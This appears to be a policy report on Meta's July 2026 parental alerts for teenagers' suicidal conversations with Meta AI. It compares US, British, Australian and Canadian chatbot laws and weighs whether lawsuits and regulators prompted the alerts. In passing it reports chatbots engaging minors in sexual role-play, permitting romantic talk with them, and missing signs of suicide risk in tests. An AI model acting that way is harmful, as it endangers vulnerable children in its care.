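Meta publicly promised alerts for AI conversations on 26 February 2026 and launched them on 16 July. Events between those dates could have affected the timing or design of the alerts, but not the promise.

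| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Before the promise |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Before the promise |
| 26 January 2026 | New Mexico chatbot documents become public | Before the promise |
| 24 March 2026 | New Mexico jury verdict | Between the promise and the launch |
| 25 March 2026 | Los Angeles jury verdict | Between the promise and the launch |
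| May 2026 | New Mexico nuisance trial | Between the promise and the launch |
| 6 August 2026 | New Mexico nuisance ruling | After the launch |
| 26 August 2026 | Multistate settlement | After the launch |
| October 2026 | States sue OpenAI | After the launch |

The pressure on Meta began before the August decisions. According to the Oregon Department of Justice, Meta and the states had been negotiating for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides. Meta therefore knew something of what the states wanted while it was developing the alerts, and it made the February promise during the New Mexico jury trial. However, the negotiations were private, and no public record shows that the states raised suicide alerts in them.

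## Which laws require chatbots to respond to suicide risk

No court order or settlement had required Meta to alert parents, so only a statute or a regulator's code could have legally obliged it to. By July 2026 several places had rules on chatbots and suicide, which impose four separate duties. A company may have to keep a crisis protocol, which usually means showing a helpline to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. It may also have to restrict what its chatbot says to minors, check users' ages, or inform a parent.

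A law can impose one of these duties without the others, and some are much harder to meet. Meta can show a helpline to every user without knowing who they are. To inform a parent, it has to know that the user is a minor, judge the risk from the conversation, and have a way to reach the right adult.

### The two state laws in force before the alerts

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. Under the official text, published by the New York State Senate as *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), nobody may provide an "AI companion" in the state without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". At a minimum, the provider must detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the national 988 hotline.

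New York's duty covers users of all ages, so companies do not have to find out who is a minor. The notice goes to the user. Companies must also disclose that the companion is an AI. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A single violation lasting a full year would total up to about $5.5 million, a very small sum for Meta.

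California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. As part of the protocol, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. They must also publish details of the protocol online.

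Three further duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. SB 243 does not require the operator to check users' ages, so a teenager who claims to be an adult may get none of these protections. It also does not require the operator to tell parents anything.

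The penalties differ from New York's. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order to stop the violation. The law sets no fine that a state agency can impose, but it doesn't rule out action under other laws.

SB 243 may also make public how many crisis referrals Meta issues, a figure the company has not published. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these helpline notices they issued to users in the previous calendar year, and the office must post the data. The first reports should therefore cover 2026, the year the alerts began, but they will not include the number of alerts to parents or a breakdown by age.

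### Whether Meta AI is a companion chatbot

These laws apply to Meta only if its products meet their definitions. Its AI characters easily meet them because they can keep up a relationship with a user, but Meta had already closed the characters to teenagers. It is less clear whether Meta AI meets the definitions.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can address in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This includes showing human-like traits and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

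The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used "only" for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship across conversations or tend to provoke emotional responses.

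#### The case for including it

The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker built it for. Meta AI answers in a conversational voice and remembers details about users between chats. Some teenagers use general chatbots for emotional support, which is some evidence that such products can meet a social need. The productivity exclusion does not help Meta much because it includes the word "only", and an assistant that edits an essay and then responds to a complaint about a friend has more than one use.

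Several law firms read the definition this way. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots that can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts them to. Bass, Berry & Sims advised that, outside the exclusions, a chatbot's purpose does not by itself determine whether the definition covers it. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might cover virtual assistants. Firms that advise companies have an incentive to warn about broad liability, but their reading follows the wording closely.

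The exclusion for speakers also supports the reading that the definition covers more than products sold as companions. Otherwise, legislators would have had no need to exempt a speaker that plays music and sets timers.

California's second chatbot law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, is further evidence that the definition covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. It reuses the first law's definition and is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a boy who had confided in ChatGPT. The legislature would be unlikely to name the law after him if it didn't cover the chatbot he used.

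#### The case for leaving it out

Meta could answer that the word "companion" must limit which chatbots the law covers. Almost every modern assistant adapts its replies and sounds human, so the broad reading would cover nearly all of them and make the word redundant. SB 243 does not define "social needs". A June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature described companion chatbots as products marketed for emotional support, whereas Meta presents its assistant as a source of snack ideas and homework help.

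Meta could also argue that the law requires a chatbot to be able to sustain a relationship, and that remembering a user's preferences doesn't amount to sustaining one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists that ability among the elements of the definition and interprets the law as focused on "foreseeable use in emotionally oriented contexts". Even under that interpretation, Meta would struggle to call emotional use by teenagers unforeseeable, because it trains Meta AI to respond to it.

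The argument for including Meta AI is stronger in California, mainly because legislators wrote "capable of" into the definition and "only" into the exclusion. A court could still disagree. Meta has little reason to contest whether SB 243 applies, since Meta AI already refers teenagers who seem to be thinking about suicide to helplines.

Meta has a better argument that New York's 2025 law does not cover Meta AI. The law covers systems that simulate a human relationship, and its definition refers to retaining a user's history and starting unsolicited exchanges. The Future of Privacy Forum says this makes it slightly narrower than California's. The law also exempts any system used "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to the business group EACCNY. Meta could plausibly say that most people use Meta AI primarily to look things up, even if some confide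 in it.

The definitions have become a main target of lobbying. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

### Adam's Law in California

Newsom signed Adam's Law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, eight weeks after Meta launched the alerts. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill hours after signing a chatbot law. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). This time even OpenAI supported the chatbot bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

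Lecher also wrote that a chatbot's operator must alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, is weaker. When an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child
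- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline.

A company can therefore comply by adding a call button and never contacting the parent. It also decides for itself whether a threat is credible and imminent, so a company that defines those terms narrowly will rarely have to add the button or contact the parent. But a company that notifies a parent must tell the child. It must also warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about signs of risk.

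The June version of the bill would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a child's account showing a substantial risk of harm, according to the legislature's analysis that month. Legislators later replaced the 12-hour limit with "as soon as practicable", raised the threshold to an imminent threat, and added the helpline alternative. By 1 July, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, calling it too prescriptive and burdensome, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The analysis does not show which objections led to which changes.

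Adam's Law requires an operator to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must do so as soon as practicable, if it can, unless it has already sent a notice. This duty applies whether or not accounts are linked. The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family that wanted to sue.

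#### How Meta's alerts compare

Suppose a 15-year-old in Sacramento, whose account is linked to her father's, tells Meta AI that she will kill herself tonight. In July 2026, SB 243 required Meta to refer her to a helpline, assuming the law covers Meta AI, and Meta's own policy was to alert her father as well. From July 2027, the law will also require Meta either to notify her father or to connect her directly to a helpline.

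If a teenager writes only that nobody would miss her, the new provision on imminent threats probably won't apply. Meta might still alert a parent, because it sends alerts when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta's rule therefore covers more conversations than the law does. But Meta may fall short of the law in how it treats the teenager, since it has not said whether it tells her when it alerts a parent or whether it withholds alerts that could put her in danger at home.

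Other parts of the law would change Meta AI more. By default, operators must limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and disable the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway for those 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also let parents block a child under 16 from the chatbot altogether, which Meta said in October 2025 it would not offer for Meta AI.

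Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. They must also publish a child safety policy that outlines their crisis protocol. An independent auditor must check their compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The operator must post a summary of the audit report, but the full report is not public.

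#### Age checks, dates and penalties

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. On apps, according to Eichen and Leong, operators will largely determine age from an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes on. For web browsers, they will have to follow regulations that the attorney general is due to finish by the end of 2026. The draft regulations allow facial age estimation and identity documents but don't count a user's own statement of age as sufficient. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation.

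The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties, including those on crisis response and parents, start on 1 July 2027. SB 243's break reminders and sexual content rules for known minors seem to end in January, because the law delays their replacements until July but not their deletion. The older crisis protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over most of the safety duties, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

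### New York's second law

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law against "unsafe AI companion features" for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, described it as going further than the state's existing rules. Whether Meta AI counts as a companion hardly matters, because the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It exempts tools for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics, and Meta AI clearly can.

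The law bans twelve kinds of feature. Several concern suicide risk directly, including responses that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or that encourage a child to keep the conversations secret or avoid seeking help. Others imitate friendship, for example by claiming human emotions, flattering the user or implying a personal relationship.

Two of the bans could make it harder to identify a suicidal teenager. One bars a chatbot from using information about a user's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Teenagers often disclose suicidal thoughts gradually, so a chatbot that cannot use earlier disclosures may misread a later remark. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text has no such exception. It is unclear whether the ban would also apply to separate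 detection software such as Meta's.

The other ban covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager hints at despair, asking whether they are thinking about suicide is arguably a direct response, but a cautious company might program its chatbot not to ask. The attorney general can issue regulations, which could settle both points.

Companies may offer the banned features only to users they have verified as adults by approved methods. They must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the data after the check. They may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms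 trained on it. The 2025 crisis protocol law remains in force alongside the new one, and neither requires companies to inform parents.

### Congress and the threat to state laws

The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, has advanced further than any other federal proposal specifically on chatbots and children. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office.

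The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, which made it available for a vote but did not schedule one. The legislative tracker Bill Sponsor listed no floor vote at that point. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's language was too broad.

Other senators have since proposed less drastic bills. On 23 June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would create a federal framework for chatbot safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Two weeks after Meta's launch, Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging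 self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. The proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. When Hochul signed New York's law in late October, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

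Congress could also weaken existing protections by overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but that December President Trump issued one directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told officials drafting a federal override to leave child safety laws alone.

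The idea returned in September 2026 in a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed an override without an exception for child safety, California could lose Adam's Law before most of the law's duties took effect.

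### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has no separate section for chatbots. Services within its scope that children are likely to use must protect them from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If a service allows such content for adults, it must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. These duties took effect in July 2025.

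Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the act applies to chatbots that users create and share with other users, which describes many of Meta's AI characters. It also said AI tools that search several websites can count as search services. A private conversation in which Meta AI writes every reply without searching the web is much harder to fit into either category.

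In February 2026 the British government promised to close this gap by making all chatbot providers meet the act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the change would help against a chatbot that urged a teenager to kill themselves. It would not by itself require a company to do anything when a teenager discloses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot answers lawfully. The act also does not require companies to tell parents about such a disclosure.

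Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes in September 2025 that explicitly cover AI companion chatbots from 9 March 2026. Companies must prevent these chatbots from exposing children to sexual, violent or self-harm material, including by checking ages where the risk warrants it. In October 2025 the commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies but not Meta, asking how they protected children. The codes sort services by type and risk, so it is less clear how they apply to a general assistant such as Meta AI. They mainly restrict what children can see, and do not require companies to alert parents to a suicidal conversation.

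Canada had only a proposed law, Bill C-34, which reached Parliament in June 2026, about a month before Meta launched its alerts in Canada. A Canadian bill must pass both houses and receive royal assent to become law, and nothing indicates that C-34 had completed those steps by 16 July.

### Whether the alerts were legal compliance

On 16 July 2026, neither California nor New York required Meta to alert parents, and Britain, Australia and Canada appear not to have required this either. Other US states also have chatbot laws, and one of them may have had a narrower requirement, but that would not explain why Meta launched the alerts in four countries.

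A company could leave parental alerts out of its crisis protocol and still do everything the two state laws specify. But the laws are open-ended. New York requires reasonable efforts at "addressing" suicidal statements, and both laws describe a helpline referral as a minimum. A company that included parental alerts in its protocol could therefore arguably call them "compliance".

These laws therefore did not require Meta to send the alerts or to keep sending them. They also set no deadline for sending an alert and no standard for how many dangerous conversations Meta's detection software must catch. Meta AI's crisis replies are better described as compliance, because they provide the referral that both states require, and the detection software may also help Meta meet New York's duty to detect suicidal statements. From July 2027, the alerts could count towards compliance in California as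 one of the two responses to an imminent threat that Adam's Law allows.

The table covers the enacted laws and codes, and leaves out bills.

| Law and whom it binds | Crisis protocol | Content limits for minors | Age check | Informing a parent | Start date | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act: services within its scope | No specific duty for chatbots | Yes | Yes, if the service allows the most harmful content | No | July 2025 for child safety duties | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
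| New York's 2025 law: providers of AI companions | Yes, for all users | No | No | No | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243: operators of companion chatbots | Yes, for all users | Sexual content, for known minors | No | No | 1 January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Australia's industry codes: services with companion chatbots | Not the codes' main concern | Yes | Yes, depending on risk | No | 9 March 2026 | About A$50 million |
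| New York's 2026 law: providers of most conversational AI | No new duty; the 2025 law still applies | Yes, twelve banned features | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 | $25,000 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law: operators of companion chatbots | Yes, with added duties for children | Yes | Yes, or protect all users as children | One of two options for an imminent threat; required, if practicable, after a known death or serious self-harm | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |

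## How far the pressure explains the alerts

No law or court order required the alerts, so Meta chose to build them. Whether the alerts meet critics' demands doesn't show whether outside pressure led to that choice. Meta might have met a demand for its own reasons, or lawsuits might have pushed it to build a feature that none of its critics requested.

### Outside events and Meta's changes

| Date | Outside event | Meta's change |
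|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Senator Markey writes to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots | |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | |
| 26 April 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports sexual role-play | |
| Late May 2025 | 28 attorneys general write to Meta | |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters describes the leaked content standards | |
| 15 August 2025 | Hawley opens an investigation | |
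| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
| 28 August 2025 | Common Sense Media publishes its tests of Meta AI | |
| 29 August 2025 | | Retraining on self-harm and romantic talk |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions | |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate | |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches notices to parents | |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | |
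| 17 October 2025 | | Parental controls for AI characters announced |
| 23 January 2026 | | Pause on teenagers' access to AI characters announced |
| 26 January 2026 | New Mexico chatbot documents become public | |
| 2 February 2026 | New Mexico jury trial begins | |
| 26 February 2026 | | Search alerts announced, chatbot alerts promised |
| 24 and 25 March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta | |
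| April 2026 | | Parents can see conversation topics |
| 16 July 2026 | | Parental alerts launched |
| 6 August 2026 | New Mexico nuisance ruling | |
| 26 August 2026 | Multistate settlement | |

### What Meta changed before the alerts

#### The retraining of August 2025

The day after The Washington Post covered Common Sense Media's tests, Meta announced that it was retraining its chatbots. Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* reports that spokesperson Stephanie Otway said the company was training the chatbots "not to engage with teens" on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to guide teenagers to expert resources instead. The changes were to reach teenagers in English-speaking countries over the next few weeks.

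The retraining also covered romantic and sexual conversation. Meta limited teenagers to AI characters focused on education and creativity, which blocked their access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

Otway's explanations are hard to reconcile. In the statement to Engadget, she said Meta had built in protections for teenagers from the start and was adding more "as an extra precaution". But The Decoder reported that she had also admitted the earlier guidelines were inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes". The admission fits the timing better, since Meta announced the changes before it had finished making them.

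The quick fix may have caused a later problem, the abrupt replies that Meta was using clinicians' feedback to correct by July 2026.

#### The parental controls of October 2025

On 17 October Mosseri and Wang announced the controls that would let parents block AI characters and see what topics their teenager discussed with AI. Until then, parents could see whether a teenager was chatting with AI characters and could cap total time on the app at as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta planned to introduce the controls in English on Instagram early in 2026, starting in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. The alerts later began in the same four countries.

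*Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* (Parisi, 2025) places Meta's announcement of new parental controls in the context of the FTC's orders the previous month. The announcement also came on the day of Senator Hawley's second deadline for documents, which he had set in a letter criticising weak parental controls. The timing could be a coincidence, because Meta had announced its 13+ content setting earlier that week and may have planned the two together. Even so, Meta had good reason to want something to show Congress and the FTC that month.

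The October announcement did not mention alerts about suicide, although OpenAI had launched its own less than three weeks before.

#### The withdrawal of AI characters in January 2026

Meta closed its AI characters to teenagers before delivering the parental controls it had promised. Spokesperson Sophie Vogel said Meta was already developing a new version of the characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build the controls twice, according to *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a Verge article reprinted by Ammon News.

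That explains why Meta did not add controls to the old characters, but not why it cut off teenagers' access in the meantime, when it could have left them with the limited group of characters it had approved in the autumn. Concern about risk, or about how the characters would look in court, would explain the pause better. Storyboard18's *No more AI friends as Meta blocks teen access to AI characters* noted that Meta was then preparing for the Los Angeles trial and asking the New Mexico judge to exclude research on social media and young people's mental health.

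Meta described its pause on teenagers' access to AI characters as temporary. According to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, it planned a version for teenagers that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta had not announced that teenagers could use the characters again when the alerts launched in mid-July 2026, and there is no sign that it has restored access since.

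#### The view of conversation topics

The list of topics that parents could see from April 2026 was the part of the October plan that went ahead despite the pause, because it also covered Meta AI. Parents see the topics separately for each app, so a mother who checks only Instagram will miss the topics her son raised on Messenger.

Meta introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council in the same announcement. Some members come from Meta's existing advisory groups on suicide, youth and body image, and others are newcomers affiliated with several universities and the National Council for Suicide Prevention. Meta said the council gave valuable input on the topic list. It also said the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the number.

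### The argument that pressure caused the alerts

The case for pressure as the cause rests on four premises:

1. The demands came before the alerts.
2. Meta had resisted parental controls for its chatbots.
3. The alerts fit the complaints.
4. Meta was on trial, or about to be, when it promised and launched them.

All four are at least partly true, but they support the conclusion to very different degrees.

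Meta faced demands over its AI chatbots before it promised the alerts. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots as early as September 2023, according to a later letter from Markey's office. By the time Meta promised the alerts in February 2026, dozens of attorneys general, several senators and the FTC had also contacted the company.

The order of events is most useful as evidence that pressure caused a response when the response comes quickly and matches the complaint. The August 2025 retraining meets both conditions. Within about two weeks of the leak, Meta had promised to train its chatbots to avoid self-harm, which the newspaper had reported on, and romantic talk, which the leaked standards had allowed. Meta promised the alerts six months after the leak, and no official had asked for them. For the alerts, the order of events shows little more than that the pressure came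 first.

**The premise that Meta had resisted parental controls** comes from the New Mexico documents. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the generative AI team's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark" (Zuckerberg), according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. If the message is accurate, Meta later changed its position, and the public criticism of 2025 is an obvious possible reason.

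But the refusal concerned an off switch, not alerts, and Meta only partly reversed it, still declining in October 2025 to offer a switch for Meta AI. The refusal is therefore better evidence about the October controls than about the alerts. The documents were published three months after those controls, so their publication cannot explain the controls either.

**The alerts fit some of the complaints.** After its August tests, Common Sense Media called for human review of sensitive conversations and more parental oversight, and the parents who testified in September said they had not known what a chatbot was telling their children. The officials' letters were mostly about sexual conversations, which the alerts do not address. Meta answered those letters with the retraining and perhaps with the pause on characters. If the letters contributed to the alerts, they probably did so by making Meta's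 treatment of teenagers a general liability.

Meta promised the chatbot alerts in the same post as the search alerts, while juries in two states were hearing cases against it. Mosseri had arrived to testify in Los Angeles 15 days before the post. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said Instagram was "clearly making this move now because the company is currently on trial" (Ortutay, 2026, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*).

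Golin may be right, but he inferred Meta's motive from the date, which is weak evidence. Meta had trials under way or approaching from February to August 2026, so a safety feature launched at random in the first eight months of the year would usually have come out during a trial or within weeks of one. Meta had also studied search behaviour and consulted advisers before it announced the search alerts, though the trials could still have determined when it chose to announce them.

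The launch date is even weaker evidence that pressure led to the alerts. Meta had promised in February to share more news "in the coming months", and a July launch is consistent with an ordinary development schedule.

### Rival explanations

#### Advice from parents and experts

Meta says it worked with parents and experts, and some of this account has support from outside the company. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, who advocated for the alerts, says parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm, a reason that does not depend on lawsuits.

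Advice explains the design of the alerts better than their timing. Meta had suicide advisers long before 2026, and the announcements mention no new finding or recommendation that would explain why it acted then. Magid does not say when he began to press for alerts. If he or another adviser had proposed them years earlier, pressure might explain why Meta finally agreed.

The growth in supervision is a more practical reason for the timing, because alerts become more useful as more families link their accounts. Without enrolment figures, it is hard to tell whether the increase was large enough to matter.

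#### OpenAI's notices to parents

OpenAI's system is the closest precedent. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 29 September 2025) describes how a parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts by invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours, turn off voice mode, image generation or the chatbot's memory, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent.

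OpenAI uses software to look for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, and if there are signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification unless the parent has opted out. The warning leaves out details of the conversation, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025).

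Meta's alerts follow almost the same plan as OpenAI's. Both companies combine automatic detection with human review, do not show parents the teenager's words, and accept some false alarms. Each said at launch that it was still working out how to contact emergency services. The main difference is that OpenAI's reviewers look for acute distress, while Meta sends an alert even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta's lower threshold should produce more alerts about teenagers who are not in danger.

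The similar designs do not prove that Meta copied OpenAI, because two companies that want to warn parents, limit false alarms and protect some privacy could easily arrive at the same system independently. But OpenAI had shown ten months before Meta's launch that such a system was practical at large scale, which made Meta's lack of one conspicuous. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who had testified against Meta that month, endorsed OpenAI's controls as "a good starting point".

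If Meta was following OpenAI, pressure still mattered, because OpenAI was under pressure too. Within days of the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI had promised the notices, and it credited policymakers, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware, with helping inform its approach. Character.AI had added parental controls in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the changes at Meta and OpenAI in 2025 as responses to criticism. A lawsuit against OpenAI may therefore have changed Meta's product through competition, without any demand on Meta.

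#### The plan already public in February

Meta promised the alerts in February, so the March verdicts and later events could not have caused its decision. The promise also suggests that the alerts simply extended Meta's search feature. Once Meta had decided to alert parents about a teenager's searches, it would have been odd to ignore the same words typed to its chatbot. If so, explaining the alerts requires explaining why Meta built the search feature.

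Meta did not mention alerts when it set out its plans for parents and AI in October 2025, but it promised them in February 2026. It may have been working on them privately before October. If not, it decided on them during the four months when the New York and California chatbot laws took effect, Common Sense Media published its second round of tests, and Meta prepared for two trials. OpenAI's notices were also available as a model throughout that period. It is therefore impossible to identify a single cause from the dates.

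#### Events after the launch

The New Mexico nuisance ruling, the multistate settlement and Adam's Law all came after 16 July, so they cannot have caused the alerts. But Meta could have been responding to events it expected. In July it was waiting for the New Mexico judge's decision, facing the multistate trial and negotiating with the states. Launching a feature that made it look responsible would have been sensible preparation.

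The settlement is modest evidence that the idea for the alerts did not come from the attorneys general. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists new notices for parents about secondary accounts, contact with suspicious accounts and attempts to change protective settings. It does not list alerts about conversations with Meta AI. The states might have left these out because Meta already sent them, but the agreement commits Meta to keeping other existing protections, such as private accounts and the 13+ content setting. If the states had pressed hard for chatbot alerts in private negotiations, those commitments would probably include them.

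#### How likely each cause is

Public criticism very likely caused the August 2025 retraining. It probably also contributed to the parental controls and the withdrawal of AI characters, though the engineering reasons Meta gave may partly explain the withdrawal.

Pressure on the whole industry is the most plausible background cause of the alerts, with OpenAI's notices as the model and experts shaping the details. Meta seems unlikely to have built them on the same schedule if nobody had sued a chatbot company or tested its products. But no public evidence connects the alerts to a particular letter, inquiry or trial. Internal records could settle the matter. A plan for chatbot alerts dated before August 2025 would support Meta's account, while a message proposing them as a response to a lawsuit would support Golin's.

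### How far the changes meet the demands

The alerts were only one of Meta's changes, and other changes did more to meet several of the demands. The ratings below are based on all the changes as of early December 2026.

| Demand | Who raised it | Meta's closest response | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Ten senators and Common Sense Media | Helpline referrals and revised replies | Partly met |
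| Informing parents | 28 attorneys general, on risks; witnesses at the Senate hearing, on danger to a child | Topic list and parental alerts | Partly met |
| No romantic talk with minors | Most of the officials who wrote to Meta | Retraining and the pause on AI characters | Met |
| Age checks | Torney, at the Senate hearing | Age-prediction software | Partly met |
| Independent testing | A mother at the hearing wanted proof of safety before release; California later required audits | Meta's own review with clinicians | Unmet |
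| Publication of results | Hawley demanded internal test results for his subcommittee | No published results for the alerts or the clinical review | Unmet |

Whether Meta has met demands on **crisis response** depends on who made them. In the letter from the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), senators asked only whether Meta had a referral procedure, and it does. Common Sense Media wanted the chatbot to recognise a crisis reliably. The chatbot missed warning signs in the November tests, and no outsider appears to have shown since then that it is reliable.

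The alerts help most with **informing parents**. They tell parents something specific about their own child, which is more than the attorneys general requested when they complained that Meta had not warned parents about its chatbots. But parents receive no alerts unless their teenager agrees to supervision. In October, Meta brought supervision tools, including the topic list and Limited Content, to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

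**Romantic talk** was the officials' main concern. Meta has made the commitment the ten senators wanted, and it went further by closing the characters most likely to break it. The rating applies to the commitment, which a persistent tester may still get Meta AI to break. Meta also intends to bring the characters back, which would raise the issue again.

Age checks have improved. In November 2026 Meta began extending its age-detection system worldwide, moving people it judges to be 13 to 17 into Teen Accounts even if they signed up as adults, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026). The system will still misjudge some users' ages. And when Meta moves a 15-year-old out of an adult account, the default protections apply immediately, but her parents get no alerts until they set up supervision with her.

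The demand for independent testing remains unmet because Meta organised the clinical review itself, and the review did not cover the alerts. An independent tester could hold scripted conversations with the AI from supervised test accounts, then record which ones led to an alert and how long each alert took. Because Meta has a person review each flagged chat, the tester would need Meta's cooperation to avoid wasting reviewers' time on invented crises.

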